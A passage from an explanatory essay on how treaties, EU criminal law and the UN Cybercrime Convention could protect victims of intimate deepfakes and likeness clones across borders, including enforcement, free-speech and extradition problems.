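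A wider treaty would first need to set a minimum right that every member must protect. Most countries could probably accept a right against intimate deepfakes and fraudulent endorsements. A right against harmless clones would be harder to agree on, because China and Germany base protection on dignity, while New York requires that the likeness be used for advertising or trade.

Members would also have to decide how to treat foreigners. Copyright treaties use national treatment, under which a country gives foreigners the same protection as its own citizens. On its own, this would do little for the woman in Madrid, because a country that gave its own citizens no claim over an embarrassing clone could give her none either. National treatment would help her only if every member also had to provide a minimum right.

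Free speech would be the hardest subject to negotiate in a treaty, because the United States could not accept one that required its courts to penalise speech the First Amendment protects. Negotiators could let each country apply its own speech rules to satire and news within its territory, which would in practice mean geo-blocking. They could reserve worldwide removal for intimate deepfakes and proven fraud.

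Finally, a treaty would have to require courts in member countries to enforce each other's orders. The Hague Judgments Convention excludes privacy and defamation, so members would need a separate rule for clones. That rule should cover final awards of money and also orders to identify a clone's maker and remove the clone, which a victim may need long before a trial ends.

A treaty could also deal with jurisdiction and judgments alone and leave each country's substantive law as it is:

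| Problem | Shared jurisdiction and judgment rules alone | A minimum right as well |
|---|---|---|
| Where to sue | Clearer | Clearer |
| No right at home | Unchanged | Solved for the clones the treaty covers |
| Different free speech rules | Courts could still refuse to enforce | Partly solved if members agree on exceptions |
| Collecting from a maker abroad | Easier | Easier, with fewer grounds for refusal |
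| Political difficulty | Considerable | Greater |

Shared procedural rules would help the woman in Madrid more than they would help an accountant in Manchester, because Spain already gives her a right and her main problem is enforcing it, while the accountant may have no claim to enforce. But even the woman in Madrid would have a stronger case before a foreign judge if that judge's own country recognised the same wrong.

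A narrow treaty looks more useful than a broad one, because waiting for agreement on every minor use, such as an audiobook narrated in a cloned voice, would leave victims of the worst cases without help for years. Countries could begin with intimate deepfakes and add financial fraud later. They could agree that publishing intimate deepfakes is a legal wrong, and promise to recognise each other's orders to identify makers and remove images.

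### The criminal-law route

Governments have gone furthest towards common rules in criminal law. The EU's directive on violence against women, adopted in May 2024, requires countries to punish anyone who makes and then publishes, without a person's consent, material that falsely shows them in sexually explicit activity, if this is likely to cause them serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison. Countries have until 14 June 2027 to put the directive into national law.

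The directive also requires measures for the prompt removal of such material, including the power to give hosts binding orders, and gives victims a right to claim compensation from offenders. Its wording on manipulated material refers to sexually explicit activity, so a country might argue that it doesn't have to cover a fake picture of someone merely standing nude. Denmark is not bound by the directive because it has an opt-out from EU criminal law, although section 264e already covers much of the same conduct.

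If the maker lives in Lyon, common offences make it easier for Spanish and French police to work together. The directive does not bind the Philippines. Spain may extend its jurisdiction to crimes committed abroad against people who live in Spain, but if the maker lives in Manila, its police would still need Philippine help to search his home or arrest him.

Spain and the Philippines have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which provides for cooperation in collecting electronic evidence. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could extend such cooperation to more countries. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect, but does not seem to have reached that number by early December 2026. Human rights groups object that governments could use its evidence-sharing powers against journalists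 and critics.

Article 16 of the UN treaty requires members to make it a crime to share someone's intimate images without consent. It may not cover deepfakes, because it defines an intimate image as a "visual recording" of a person that "was private at the time of the recording". If an app put the face of the woman in Madrid on an invented body, nobody recorded a private moment of hers. The words "made by any means" support a broader reading. Even then, members may require proof that the offender intended to cause harm.

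A member could go further and punish intimate deepfakes under its own law, as many countries already do. But extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. If the maker's country punished only the sharing of real recordings, it could comply with a narrow reading of Article 16 and still refuse to extradite him to Spain.
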